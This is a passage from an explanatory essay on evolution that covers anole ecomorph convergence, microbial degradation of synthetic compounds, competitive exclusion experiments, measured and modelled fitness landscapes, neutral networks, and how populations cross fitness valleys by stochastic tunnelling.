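The best-documented case in nature is the *Anolis* lizards, or anoles, of the Greater Antilles (Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico). The islands share a set of habitat specialists, or *ecomorphs*, which biologists name after where they live. Trunk-ground anoles sit low on tree trunks and have long legs, presumably for jumping down and chasing insects. Twig anoles are slender, with short legs that help them creep along narrow branches.

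Losos, Jackman and colleagues (1998), in *Historical contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of island lizards*, compared the lizards' DNA and found that the ecomorphs had evolved separately on different islands, rather than each evolving once and then spreading. With two possible exceptions, members of the same ecomorph on different islands were not close relatives. The best family tree required at least 17 changes from one ecomorph to another, and the researchers could statistically rule out every tree with fewer than 15.

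The match is not complete, as the species counts in Losos, Glor and colleagues' *Adaptation, Speciation, and Convergence* (2006) show.

| Type of anole | Cuba | Hispaniola | Puerto Rico | Jamaica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk-ground | 14 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Trunk-crown | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Crown-giant | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Twig | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Grass-bush | 15 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Trunk | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
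| Other specialists | 12 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Jamaica has no grass-bush anoles, and neither Jamaica nor Puerto Rico has trunk anoles. The last row covers 21 species with no counterpart on another island, including a leaf-litter lizard on Hispaniola and a group of slow, snail-eating anoles on Cuba.

Because there are so many exceptions, biologists might have picked out a few striking matches among mostly dissimilar lizards. Mahler, Ingram and colleagues checked for this in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (2013), using body measurements of each species. Losos, a co-author, explains in *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (2013), on the blog Anole Annals, that a typical species was much more similar to its nearest match on another island than chance would predict. The team also estimated how many local peaks the lizards had evolved towards, and again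 found far more convergence than expected.

Mahler and colleagues also conclude that an island's area affects whether lineages reach new adaptive peaks. All but one of the unmatched species live on Cuba and Hispaniola, the two largest islands, which fits this conclusion. However, smaller islands may also lack some of the resources these species use. Although the anoles are strong evidence that similar niches tend to be filled by similar species, they provide little evidence of how quickly this happens. Amber fossils show that at least one ecomorph lived on Hispaniola more than 20 million years ago, so lineages on Jamaica and Puerto Rico may have had a long time to fill the gaps there.

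Anoles are famous partly because they are unusual, so anyone judging from them alone would overestimate how predictably niches fill. Losos (2010) reviewed many such cases in *Adaptive Radiation, Ecological Opportunity, and Evolutionary Determinism* and found that whole sets of matching species rarely evolve more than once. When they do, the lineages are usually close relatives on islands or in lakes in the same region. Few other groups in the West Indies have diversified much, although most have been there as long as the anoles. The day geckos of the Indian Ocean islands resemble anoles in size, diet and habits, but they never produced twig or grass specialists. Losos suggests that chameleons, which specialise in narrow perches, may have kept the geckos off twigs on Madagascar, or that the geckos evolved differently because their feet and limbs differ from those of anoles.

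### Can microbes digest anything?

Synthetic chemicals provide a more direct test because biologists know roughly when each one became available as food. Some microbiologists have proposed a *principle of microbial infallibility*, which is the idea that microbes can degrade any organic compound if the right organism and conditions are present. *Sated by a Zero-Calorie Sweetener* quotes an early version: "some organism exists which can, under suitable conditions, oxidise any substance" that can theoretically be oxidised.

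The microbiologist Martin Alexander, who is closely associated with this debate, emphasised microbes' failures to break down some molecules. His *Environmental and microbiological problems arising from recalcitrant molecules* cites his own 1965 review of "molecular recalcitrance and microbial fallibility". *Soil Pollution*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian teaching programme NPTEL, credits him with the narrower claim that no *natural* organic compound totally resists biodegradation in favourable conditions. The notes' proposed explanation is that natural polymers arose slowly enough for decomposers to evolve alongside them.

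As worded, the infallibility principle is almost impossible to refute. If nothing degrades a compound, a defender can always say that the right organism hasn't turned up yet or that the conditions were wrong. The principle is testable only if it includes a deadline, and the evidence for that version is mixed.

Bacteria in wastewater can now live on the sweetener acesulfame as their only source of carbon. Acesulfame has been in worldwide use since the 1990s and once passed through sewage works almost unchanged. *Sated by a Zero-Calorie Sweetener* concludes that the pathway for degrading it took around 25 years to evolve. Acesulfame is non-toxic and easy for microbes to take up, so its unfamiliar structure was the only obstacle. The ability to degrade the herbicide atrazine, discussed earlier, also took a few decades to evolve. *Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments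 into the 21st century* (2022) mentions many other cases in which enzymes evolved to transform previously non-biodegradable substances. It also warns that tests of persistence often count any change in a microbial community as adaptation, even if microbes that could already degrade the substance merely became more common. The disappearance of a compound is therefore not always evidence that a new ability has evolved.

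Other compounds, including polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) and the insecticide DDT, can persist much longer, for decades or even centuries, according to *Exploring Microbial Ecosystem Services for Environmental Stress Amelioration* (2025). Many pollutants also harm the microbes that might otherwise feed on them. *Evolution of pollutant biodegradation* (2025) lists damage to cell membranes, DNA and enzymes.

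Whether microbes can break down a fluorinated chemical depends on how much of its carbon chain is fluorinated. *Enriching microbes capable of fluorotelomer acid defluorination* (2026) distinguishes *perfluoroalkyl* compounds, whose carbon chains are fully fluorinated, from *polyfluoroalkyl* ones, whose chains are only partly fluorinated. Researchers have often seen microbes transform the partly fluorinated compounds in soil and sewage sludge, though transforming part of a molecule is a much smaller step than living on it. The carbon atoms without fluorine presumably give existing enzymes a place to start. For the fully fluorinated acids, the evidence is weak and inconsistent, and the consensus is still that they do not biodegrade under realistic environmental conditions.

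Recent reviews are similarly cautious. *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS)* (2026) notes that microbes have removed fluorine mainly under laboratory conditions, and *Advanced Degradation and Remediation Strategies for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFASs)* (2026) describes biological treatment as generally slow and specific to particular compounds. Bacterial communities designed by researchers may get further. *Convergent GenX biodegradation by genomically designed and functionally screened synthetic bacterial consortia* (2026) reports that such communities degrade GenX, a fluorinated compound that manufacturers introduced in the 2000s. If so, the lack of a natural degrader is weak evidence that biological degradation is impossible.

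Microbes have had less than a century to adapt to mass-produced plastics, but lack of time can't be the whole reason plastics persist, since bacteria adapted to atrazine and acesulfame within decades. A plastic's molecules are also too large to enter a cell, so a microbe has to digest them outside, where its neighbours share the benefit of its enzymes, as with the soil microbes in the previous section.

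Even some natural compounds may resist digestion. In incubations described in *Investigating the Stability of Individual Carboxylate-Rich Alicyclic Molecules* (2025), microbes from natural waters completely consumed several dissolved compounds but left some ring-shaped acids, of a class common in such waters, largely untouched. Short incubations can't rule out slow degradation, so this is weak evidence against Alexander's narrower claim.

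### How incumbents keep newcomers out

Competition pushes populations into open niches, but it also protects species that already occupy a niche. Brockhurst, Colegrave and colleagues (2007), in *Niche Occupation Limits Adaptive Radiation in Experimental Microcosms*, tested this with *Pseudomonas*. They used 18 specialised strains, six of each main type, to assemble communities with different niches filled. They then added the unspecialised ancestor, at one cell per hundred residents, and left the vials unshaken for three days. A genetic difference let them tell the ancestor's descendants from the residents.

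The newcomers evolved new wrinkly spreaders in 30 of the 36 communities without resident wrinkly spreaders, but in none of the 33 communities with them. A single resident strain had the same effect as several. Wrinkly residents also kept the newcomers from evolving into fuzzy spreaders, which appeared in 7 of the 36 communities without wrinkly residents and in none of the others. An incumbent can therefore close other niches as well as its own. The mutations still occur, but the founding rate Λ falls because the mutants no longer have the advantage they need to become established.

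Three days is short, and Brockhurst and colleagues note that diversity can grow over longer periods as bacteria evolve to feed on one another's waste. Howells and colleagues grew *P. fluorescens* and *E. coli* separately and together for eight weeks, with five populations in each treatment. In all five populations grown alone, *E. coli* evolved a second type that formed small colonies, but it did so in none of the populations grown with *P. fluorescens*. *P. fluorescens* still split into its smooth and wrinkly types when grown with *E. coli*, so competition that stops one species from diversifying may have little effect on the other's diversification.

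Competitors can increase diversity. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Interspecific Niche Competition Increases Morphological Diversity in Multi-Species Microbial Communities*, grew *P. fluorescens* with different combinations of four other bacterial species. More types of *P. fluorescens* emerged when the competitors were more varied, because a varied group was more likely to include a species that held back the dominant *P. fluorescens* type and left room for the others. Whether newcomers diversify therefore depends more on which niches their competitors occupy than on how many species are present.

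Evidence from anoles suggests that an incumbent's advantage can last for millions of years. The same ecomorphs evolved repeatedly on different islands, but most evolved only once on each island. Losos and colleagues conclude that the first lineage to fill a niche kept the others out. Introduced anoles provide independent support, since they have failed to become invasive where a similar species already lives but have spread where none does. For other animals and plants, Losos's review finds little evidence in the fossil record that one group has often displaced another by outcompeting it, although there are exceptions.

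### Why some combinations stay empty

Potential niches can also stay empty when there are more combinations of resources than species that can coexist. *The coexistence problem revisited* (Barabás, 2017) illustrates this with birds. If seeds come in three sizes and three shades, there are nine kinds of seed, and nine species could each specialise in one. Now suppose the seeds differ only in size, but birds also need nest sites, which may be high, medium or low. There are again nine combinations, but a bird that eats small seeds and nests low competes for food with all other small-seed eaters, wherever they nest. Only six separate factors limit the birds, three sizes of seed and three kinds of nest site, so at most six species can coexist and at least three combinations stay empty.

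The difference is whether one resource can replace another. A bird can eat a dull seed instead of a shiny one, but food cannot replace a nest site. As separate needs are added, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of limiting factors. If organisms had five separate needs and each could be met in ten ways, there would be 100,000 combinations but only 50 limiting factors. Ecologists know of technical exceptions to the rule that species cannot outnumber limiting factors, but the exceptions would have to be very large to fill so many combinations.

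Barabás was commenting on a mathematical model, published the same year, that reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how much species overlap. The model multiplies the overlaps when resources can replace each other, so two species that differ completely in one respect do not compete. It adds them when resources cannot replace each other, so two species with different nest sites still compete if they eat the same seeds. In that case, selection drives species apart in every respect at once and leaves most combinations unused. Barabás doubts that this way of calculating competition will generalise beyond the model, but he reaches the main conclusion by counting the limiting factors.

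Chance may determine which combinations fill. *Finding your niche* gives the example of one place where birds eat small seeds and nest high or eat large seeds and nest low, and another where the pattern is reversed. A biologist studying the first place might infer that small seeds and low nests don't go together, yet birds in the second place live that way. The backward argument fails here even if evolution has had unlimited time and every mutation it needs.

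### What the fast cases have in common

In the fast cases, organisms gained access to a resource that no competitor was using well, but they also had other advantages. The still vials held very large populations. When the Oxford researchers repeated the experiment in vials a hundredth of the size, the outcome became far less predictable, as expected if fewer mutants arose. The necessary mutations also arose easily. Howells and colleagues explain that most wrinkly spreaders arise through mutations that disrupt the control of certain signalling proteins, which makes the cells overproduce the cellulose that holds the mat together. Many different mutations can disrupt this control, and the mutant benefits as soon as it reaches the surface. By contrast, one laboratory population of *E. coli* took more than 30,000 generations to evolve the ability to use citrate when oxygen is present, a case discussed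 in a later section.

The acesulfame degraders had decades of access to a compound that did not poison them and supplied usable carbon. The anoles had millions of years, and the first lizards on the different islands were already similar in build and development. Losos argues that such shared biology makes close relatives more likely to evolve in the same direction, which may be why most known cases of repeated diversification involve close relatives.

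It is still difficult to predict which niches will fill. Losos points out that biologists have no good independent measure of ecological opportunity. They tend to infer it when a group diversifies, and when a group fails to diversify, they can always suppose the opportunity was missing. Losos proposes measuring how selection acts on different forms, to see whether unoccupied peaks exist before anything evolves towards them. Researchers have rarely done this in the wild, and the most thorough attempts have been on Darwin's finches.

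## Can populations reach the high peaks of measured fitness landscapes?

An unoccupied peak fills only if selection can carry a population up to it. Sewall Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, doubted that it usually could. He expected selection to take a species easily to the nearest peak and leave it there, although "there will be innumerable other peaks that will be higher" beyond the surrounding valleys. R. A. Fisher disagreed. In a 1931 letter cited in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (Krug and Oros, 2023), he speculated that true peaks are very rare, because on a surface with many dimensions almost every level spot still rises in some direction.

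Both could have been right. Suppose every genotype had a random fitness. A genotype with n neighbours would be a peak with probability 1/(n + 1), since each of the n + 1 genotypes is equally likely to be the fittest. A gene of 1,000 nucleotides (the four kinds of letter in DNA) has 3,000 neighbours, so only about one genotype in 3,000 would be a peak. But there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ genotypes of that length, so there would still be more than 10⁵⁹⁸ peaks. Whether populations get stuck depends on which of these peaks selection leads to, and for most of the twentieth century biologists could not measure that.

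### How two mutations can create a valley

The table gives invented fitness values for three versions of the pond example, in which a cell may gain an altered enzyme, a transporter or both.

| Genotype | No sign epistasis | Sign epistasis | Reciprocal sign epistasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mutation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Enzyme only | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Transporter only | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
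| Both | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Accessible orders | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Peaks | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first version, each mutation always helps, so either can come first. In the second, the population can still reach the best genotype, but only if the transporter mutation comes first. In the third, each mutation is harmful without the other. This is *reciprocal sign epistasis*, and it makes the original genotype a local peak with a valley around it.

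A landscape can have more than one peak only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis. Mathematicians have extended this result to show that a landscape with n peaks must contain at least n − 1 cases of it, as Srivastava and colleagues explain in their review. The theorem assumes that no mutation is neutral. With neutral mutations, a landscape can have several peaks without any ordinary sign epistasis between pairs of mutations, though it must still contain a modified form that treats several mutations as one.

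A landscape with reciprocal sign epistasis can still have a single peak, because a third mutation may lead around the valley. For instance, a change in the cell membrane might raise fitness a little and also make the enzyme useful without the transporter. The population could then gain the membrane change, the enzyme and the transporter in turn, then lose the membrane change if it had become a burden. In principle, a landscape with many genes can have a single peak even if almost every pair of mutations shows reciprocal sign epistasis.

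### From 32 genotypes to 261,382

Biologists first tested these ideas by building every intermediate between two versions of a gene. In 2006, Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied β-lactamase, an enzyme that makes *E. coli* resistant to certain antibiotics. Five mutations separate an inefficient version from a highly efficient one. The researchers made all 32 combinations and measured the resistance each gave. The five mutations can occur in 120 different orders, and resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them. Selection therefore blocks 85% of the direct routes, but a population can still reach the highly efficient version by any of the other 18.

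A population can sometimes reach a peak even if all the direct routes look closed. In the Omicron BA.1 variant, the part of the coronavirus's spike protein that binds to human cells differs from the original virus's version by 15 mutations. These mutations can occur in about 1.3 trillion orders, and Krug and Oros report that none of these orders increases binding strength at every step. Omicron evolved anyway, so either the virus took a less direct route or selection acted on something besides binding strength.

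Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, carried out a much larger test. They edited nine nucleotides in the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an essential enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. These nucleotides encode three neighbouring amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) in a region where resistance mutations often arise. With four possible nucleotides at each of the nine positions, there are 262,144 variants. The researchers grew the bacteria together in a low dose of trimethoprim, in six parallel cultures, and sequenced the DNA before and after to see which variants had become more common. From this they estimated the fitness of 261,382 variants, or 99.7%.

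The enzyme hardly worked in 93% of the variants, so Papkou and colleagues analysed a connected landscape of 135,178 variants, made up of 18,019 working ones and their non-working neighbours. It had 514 peaks, of which 408 were less fit than the ordinary enzyme. Another 74 were much fitter and gave at least a hundred times as much resistance.

Papkou and colleagues simulated a million populations, each of which started from a random variant and acquired one beneficial mutation at a time. Of these, 76.5% reached one of the 74 high peaks, after fewer than six mutations on average. If populations ended up on peaks at random, only about 14% would reach a high one. In more detailed simulations, where several mutants could compete at once, 73.1% reached a high peak, and half of those populations needed no more than about 4,900 generations.

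The high peaks are easy to reach because their basins are very large. A peak's *basin* is the set of genotypes from which an accessible path leads to it. The median high peak's basin covered 69% of the landscape, whereas the median low peak was accessible from only 28 variants. The basins of the high peaks also overlapped almost completely, so populations that started from the same variant reached about 30 different high peaks on average. Most of the failures were due to the starting point. From about a fifth of the starting variants that the researchers examined in detail, none of 1,000 simulated populations reached a high peak.

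The 76.5% figure describes the shape of the landscape, not the chance that bacteria in a patient will become resistant. Most of the random starting points were variants with a non-working enzyme, and the researchers had to use a substitute gene to keep them alive while building the collection. The share of shortest paths that were accessible also fell with distance from a high peak, from 86% at two mutations to 21% at five and 1% at nine, the greatest distance possible in this landscape. Still, nine mutations can occur in 362,880 orders, so 1% leaves thousands of paths.

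Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024), in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape*, found a similar combination in DNA that controls genes. TetR is a bacterial protein that switches genes off by binding to particular DNA sequences. The team measured how strongly it repressed a test gene through each of 17,765 binding sites. *Navigating Spaces of the Possible*, a thesis abstract on the website of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, reports 2,092 peaks in this landscape, many of them accessible. Height here is the strength of repression, and the strongest repression is not necessarily best for the cell.

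*The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* extends the method to three more proteins, with more than 30,000 binding sites for each. According to a published review of the study, these landscapes have about as many peaks as random landscapes would.

### Why the number of peaks is a poor guide to access

It seems natural that more peaks should mean more traps. Three mathematical models show why this need not be so.

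The *House of Cards* model gives every genotype a random fitness, unrelated to the fitness of its neighbours. Suppose that d mutations separate a starting genotype from a fitter target, and that a fraction β of all genotypes have a fitness between the two. A given order of mutations is accessible only if all d − 1 intermediates lie in that range, which has probability β^(d−1), and also happen to be in rising order, which has probability 1/(d − 1)!. There are d! orders, so the expected number of accessible direct paths is

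d! × β^(d−1) / (d − 1)! = d × β^(d−1).

For ten mutations, this is about 0.02 when β is 0.5 and about 4 when β is 0.9. Long direct paths are therefore likely only from very poor genotypes to very good ones.

Detours make an accessible path considerably more likely. A population may acquire a mutation and lose it later, or pass through a letter that neither the start nor the target has. Each detour is less likely to be accessible than a direct path, but there are far more detours. Krug and Oros calculate that, for long sequences that differ at every position, accessible paths become likely once β exceeds about 0.51 with four letters, or 0.88 with two. As a result, an average peak in a random landscape with four letters is accessible from about 52.8% of genotypes, according to Srivastava and colleagues' review.

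The *NK model* is smoother. The fitness contribution of each of its N positions depends on its own state and that of K others. In a simple version, the positions are grouped into separate pairs, and each position has two variants. Each pair therefore has four combinations, each with a random fitness contribution, and total fitness is the sum over all pairs. Suppose a population starts from the genotype that differs from the best one at every position. Within a pair, it can reach the best combination unless both intermediates are worse than the start, which happens a third of the time. With 20 pairs, the chance that no pair is blocked is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%.

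In the *Rough Mount Fuji* model, fitness rises steadily towards one genotype, with a random amount added to or subtracted from each genotype's fitness. Even if the overall slope is slight, the probability of an accessible direct path from the bottom to the top approaches 100% as the sequence gets longer.

| Model with 40 positions and two variants at each | Average number of peaks | Chance of an accessible path from the opposite genotype |
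|---|---|---|
| House of Cards | 27 billion | about 12% (long-sequence estimate) |
| NK, interacting pairs | 315 | 0.03% |
| Rough Mount Fuji | fewer than House of Cards, depending on the slope | approaches 100% in long sequences |

The NK landscape has far fewer peaks than the random one, but its best genotype is much harder to reach from far away, because mutations in other pairs cannot remove a valley within one pair or open a path around it. In the random landscape, every mutation elsewhere reshuffles the fitnesses and may open a path.

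But the table covers only paths to the single best genotype from the farthest possible starting point. A population stuck with a worse combination in a few of the 20 pairs can still have the best combination in all the others, and may be very fit. So the disappearance of long paths to the best genotype weakens the forward argument less than it seems to, unless living in the niche requires that particular genotype.

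Some landscapes are both very rugged and very accessible. If any added set of mutations always contributes less to fitness, or does more harm, when the genotype already has more mutations, selection can reach every peak from the unmutated genotype by adding that peak's mutations in any order. With ten positions and two variants at each, such a landscape can have up to 252 peaks among its 1,024 genotypes. Experiments often find a weaker form of this pattern, in which beneficial mutations help less as a population becomes fitter. Papkou and colleagues found such diminishing returns in DHFR too, although their data did not fit a related model that assumes a trade-off between growing with the antibiotic and growing without it.

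### Why an accessible path does not guarantee arrival

Many populations could reach a peak with a large basin, but basins overlap, so a population that could climb any of several peaks may end up on a low one. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, measured how often simulated populations reached high peaks. In random landscapes, where an average peak is accessible from about half of all genotypes, only about 25% of populations reached one of the highest 14% of peaks.

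Li and Zhang then ran the same test on six measured landscapes, including DHFR. The share of populations that reached the top 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. Higher peaks had larger basins in all six. Papkou and colleagues had suggested that this explained the high success rate in DHFR, but the relationship was strongest in a sea anemone's fluorescent protein, where populations reached the top peaks least often. Reaching some good genotype is evidently much easier than reaching a particular one, since populations in the coronavirus landscape reached high peaks relatively often even though no direct path led from the original spike to Omicron's.

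Li and Zhang also dispute that the DHFR landscape is extremely rugged. Papkou and colleagues had estimated that a random landscape would have about as many peaks as the real one, but their estimate treated a working variant as no more likely to be a peak than any other genotype. A working variant is automatically fitter than its non-working neighbours, so only its working neighbours can prevent it from being a peak. When Li and Zhang shuffled the fitnesses among the working variants, they got about 1,487 peaks, nearly three times the real number. In Rough Mount Fuji landscapes of similar size and ruggedness, populations reached high peaks even more often than in DHFR. The DHFR success rate is therefore real, but about what one should expect from a moderately rugged landscape.

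In these simulations, populations reached high peaks much less often when landscapes were more rugged. As Li and Zhang made the random part of a Rough Mount Fuji landscape larger, the share of populations that reached the top 14% of peaks fell from 96.3% to 26.4%. In NK landscapes with nine positions, it fell from 100% with no interactions to 24.8% with the maximum number. These results are compatible with the table above because Li and Zhang compared more and less rugged landscapes of the same kind. The number of peaks is informative if biologists know what kind of landscape a gene has, but they rarely do. Li and Zhang's test is more relevant to the forward argument, since a niche fills only if a population reaches it.

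Part of the dispute is about what "navigable" should mean. Some researchers count a landscape as navigable if accessible paths to the best genotype exist, and others ask how often simulated populations follow them. Huang, Zhou and Li (2025), in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, reduced more than 100 candidate measures of landscape shape to 20. Srivastava and colleagues argue in their review that existing measures are inadequate because basin sizes and path counts do not reliably predict where populations end up. They propose *navigational ruggedness*:

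R = 1 − Σ (probability of reaching a peak × its fitness relative to the best peak).

Suppose a landscape has two peaks, one half as fit as the other. If 80% of populations reach the better peak, R is 1 − (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.1. If only 20% do, R is 0.4. The number of peaks and their heights are the same in both cases, so a measure based on those alone would give the same value for both. R is limited because it depends on the starting points and the rules of the simulation. It measures how easily a certain kind of population moves through the landscape, and a different kind might do better or worse.

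### When many genotypes have the same phenotype

Many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. For example, a great many sequences of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, fold into the same shape. If fitness depends only on the shape, a mutation that leaves the shape unchanged is neutral. A set of genotypes that share a phenotype and are linked by neutral mutations is a *neutral network*. A population can drift across the network without losing fitness. As it drifts, different genotypes come within one mutation of it, and eventually these may include one with a better phenotype that was out of reach at the start.

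Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, worked out how this affects the number of traps. If ε different phenotypes border a network and every phenotype has a random fitness, the network is a peak with probability 1/(ε + 1). This is the formula for single genotypes, but counting neighbouring phenotypes instead of neighbouring genotypes. The probability is a third for a network with two neighbouring phenotypes and 1% for one with 99. Larger networks tend to border more phenotypes, so a population is likely to be on a network with many ways out. Peaks on well-connected networks also tend to be high. If fitnesses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average height is 0.75 for a peak with two neighbouring phenotypes and 0.99 for one with 99.

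In 2022, Greenbury and colleagues tested whether populations in such landscapes have a route to the best phenotype. They used realistic models of RNA folding, protein folding and the assembly of proteins into larger structures. They gave each phenotype a random fitness, then picked a target and made it the fittest. Accessible paths to the target were common even though fitness was random, provided that neutral steps counted as accessible. Aguirre's statement that fitness valleys "are very rare" in realistic landscapes with many dimensions is based on this kind of result.

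The conclusion depends on how well connected the phenotypes are. Srivastava, Louis and Martin calculated a minimum number of neighbouring phenotypes below which paths to the best phenotype should be scarce. In their simulations, the two models that fell clearly below the minimum did have few such paths. The conclusion also depends on mutations being neutral, or close enough to neutral for drift to outweigh selection. Papkou and colleagues put the effective population size of *E. coli* at more than 10⁸, so selection can act on even minute differences in fitness. Krug and Oros point out that even mutations that leave a protein unchanged are not strictly neutral.

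A neutral network can also delay a population. One set of simulations used *Biomorphs*, a model of development that produces two-dimensional shapes. Accessible paths to the target were common when similar shapes had similar fitnesses, but very few populations reached it. On average, after a million steps, 32% were still wandering across neutral networks and 68% had stopped on local peaks.

### Phenotypes that mutation rarely produces

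Neutral networks make some phenotypes easier to find than others. In the systems that biologists have studied, a few phenotypes correspond to an enormous number of genotypes, while most correspond to very few. Random mutations therefore produce those few phenotypes far more often than the rest.

The founding rate from the first section, Λ ≈ N × μ × p, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a population of a million can reach two new phenotypes. Mutations produce the common one at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per individual per generation, and it has an advantage, s, of 0.01. They produce the rare one at a rate of 10⁻⁹, and it has an advantage of 0.05. Since p is about 2s, the founding rates are 0.02 and 0.0001 per generation. The average wait is therefore 50 generations for the common phenotype and 10,000 for the rare one, even though the rare one's advantage is five times as large. Once the common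 phenotype has spread, the population may no longer be one mutation away from the rare one.

In 2014, Steffen Schaper and Ard Louis simulated populations of RNA molecules 12 nucleotides long. The populations started on a large neutral network with access to two shapes fitter than their own, one of which arose more often than the other. The more frequent shape could take over the population even when the other was fitter, an effect Schaper and Louis called the "arrival of the frequent". In other simulations, common phenotypes appeared orders of magnitude sooner than rare ones.

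Natural RNA shows some evidence of the same bias. In 2015, Louis and other colleagues found that natural RNA molecules that do not encode proteins have structural properties close to those of randomly chosen RNA sequences. If selection had searched thoroughly for the best structures, one might expect natural molecules to look less like a random sample. But Srivastava and colleagues note in their review that common structures may also work well enough, because small differences in structure may not matter much for function.

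Phenotypic bias weakens the backward argument even in a landscape without valleys. A useful phenotype may be absent because few genotypes encode it and mutation has hardly ever produced one. To infer from its absence that it is useless, we have to estimate how often it should have arisen.

### A very small sample

Huang and colleagues collected 155 landscapes in which researchers had measured nearly every combination of a chosen set of mutations. These landscapes contain about 2.2 million sequences in total, roughly half the number of possible sequences of 11 nucleotides. The genome of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million nucleotide pairs, and the number of possible genomes of that length has about 2.8 million digits.

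It is unclear whether such a small sample makes high peaks look easier or harder to reach than they are. A population on a peak in a nine-nucleotide landscape may be able to escape through a beneficial mutation at a tenth position that nobody varied. Such detours are the main reason to expect whole genomes to be more navigable than measured fragments. But if genes interact mostly in small, separate groups, as in the NK model, each extra group is another place where a long path can be blocked. The genetic code also prevents some amino acids from changing into others by a single mutation, so models that allow every change overestimate how easily populations can reach peaks.

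The choice of fragment also matters. Papkou and colleagues expect a less essential gene to have more working variants and perhaps more accessible paths. They expect fewer where amino acids depend more closely on one another, as they do at the chemically active core of an enzyme. DHFR was also favourable in one respect, because nearly all its working variants have one of two chemically similar amino acids at a key position. Similar DNA sequences encode these two amino acids, so the high peaks in effect share one large basin.

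Most of these experiments vary a single molecule that already performs a function close to the one being tested. They are a good test of whether an enzyme can become more resistant to a drug or a binding site can become stronger. Entering a new niche can require more. For example, bacteria had to bring together several genes to break down atrazine completely.

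## What happens when every route passes through lower fitness?

A population on a local peak keeps producing less fit mutants, and selection takes time to remove them. A further mutation may arise in one of these lineages before it dies out. Suppose that in the pond the transporter alone kills the cell, the altered enzyme alone lowers fitness by δ = 0.05, and the two together raise it by s = 0.05. The enzyme mutation then has to come first, so the only route to the new food leads through a fitness valley.

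### Two ways across

In a very small population, the harmful mutation can spread to every cell by drift. The transporter mutation is then beneficial and can spread by selection. Biologists call this *sequential fixation*. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) gives the chance that one harmful mutant's descendants take over a population of N cells as (e^δ − 1)/(e^(Nδ) − 1). That is about 1 in 2,900 for 100 cells and less than 10⁻²¹⁸ for 10,000 cells.

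Larger populations can cross a fitness valley by *stochastic tunnelling*. The lineage with the harmful first mutation stays rare, so most of the population never has the lower fitness. Before that lineage disappears, one of its cells acquires the second mutation, and that cell's descendants take over.

### How long tunnelling takes

Let μ₀ be the rate at which ordinary cells acquire the enzyme mutation and μ₁ the rate at which cells with the enzyme acquire the transporter. The tunnelling rate follows in three steps.

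1. The population produces N × μ₀ cells with the enzyme mutation per generation.
2. Each of these lineages shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − δ per generation. Over its lifetime it therefore contains 1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … = 1/δ cells on average, counting each generation separately. With δ = 0.05, that is 20.
3. Each of those cells produces a double mutant with probability μ₁, and the double mutant establishes itself with probability p.

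The founding rate is therefore

Λ ≈ N × μ₀ × μ₁ × p/δ.

Lineages vary widely around the average of 20. Most die out within a few generations, but about one in 20 grows to around 20 cells and lasts for around 20 generations. These few lucky lineages provide most of the opportunities for a second mutation.

With μ₀ = μ₁ = 10⁻⁹, p = 0.1 and N = 10⁹, the average wait is 500 million generations, compared with 10 generations when one mutation is enough. At one division an hour, those waits are about 57,000 years and 10 hours.

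The wait is much shorter if the enzyme alone is neutral. A neutral lineage has about a 1/T chance of surviving T generations. One that does will have grown to about T cells and had about T² opportunities for the second mutation. Success becomes likely when T² × μ₁ × p is about 1, which happens when T is about 100,000. A neutral mutant therefore has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a successful double mutant, compared with 1 in 500 million for a mutant with 5% lower fitness.

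| Population size N | Average wait if the enzyme alone costs 5% | Average wait if the enzyme alone is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 500,000 generations | about 4,000 generations |
| 10⁹ | 500 million generations | about 125,000 generations |
| 10⁴ | 50 trillion generations | about 1 billion generations |

A population of 10¹² bacteria, about as many as a litre of dense culture holds, would cross the harmful valley in 57 years, but 10⁴ bacteria would take longer than the age of the Earth. If the intermediate is neutral, a population of 10⁴ is too small for tunnelling to be the main route, because a successful lineage would usually need to be larger than the whole population. The neutral mutation has to spread to every cell first, which takes about 1/μ₀ generations.

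Weissman and colleagues derive the same formula for harmful intermediates, except that reproduction is more variable in their model, so p is about s instead of 2s and the waits are twice as long. They simulated valleys of one and two intermediates, with 500 runs for each set of values, and the results matched their theory closely. The largest errors, about 30%, were for neutral intermediates when N × μ₀ is about 1, as in the middle row of the table.

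The harmful-intermediate formula applies to the pond when it holds between about 350 and 5 × 10¹⁶ cells. In smaller populations sequential fixation is faster, and in larger ones double mutants arise almost continuously. The intermediate must also reduce fitness by well over about 0.001%. Below that threshold, a lineage usually succeeds or dies out by chance before selection has much effect on it. In a population of 10⁹, the threshold is thousands of times higher than 1/N, the usual limit below which drift outweighs selection. An intermediate can therefore be too harmful to spread by drift but still be effectively neutral for tunnelling.

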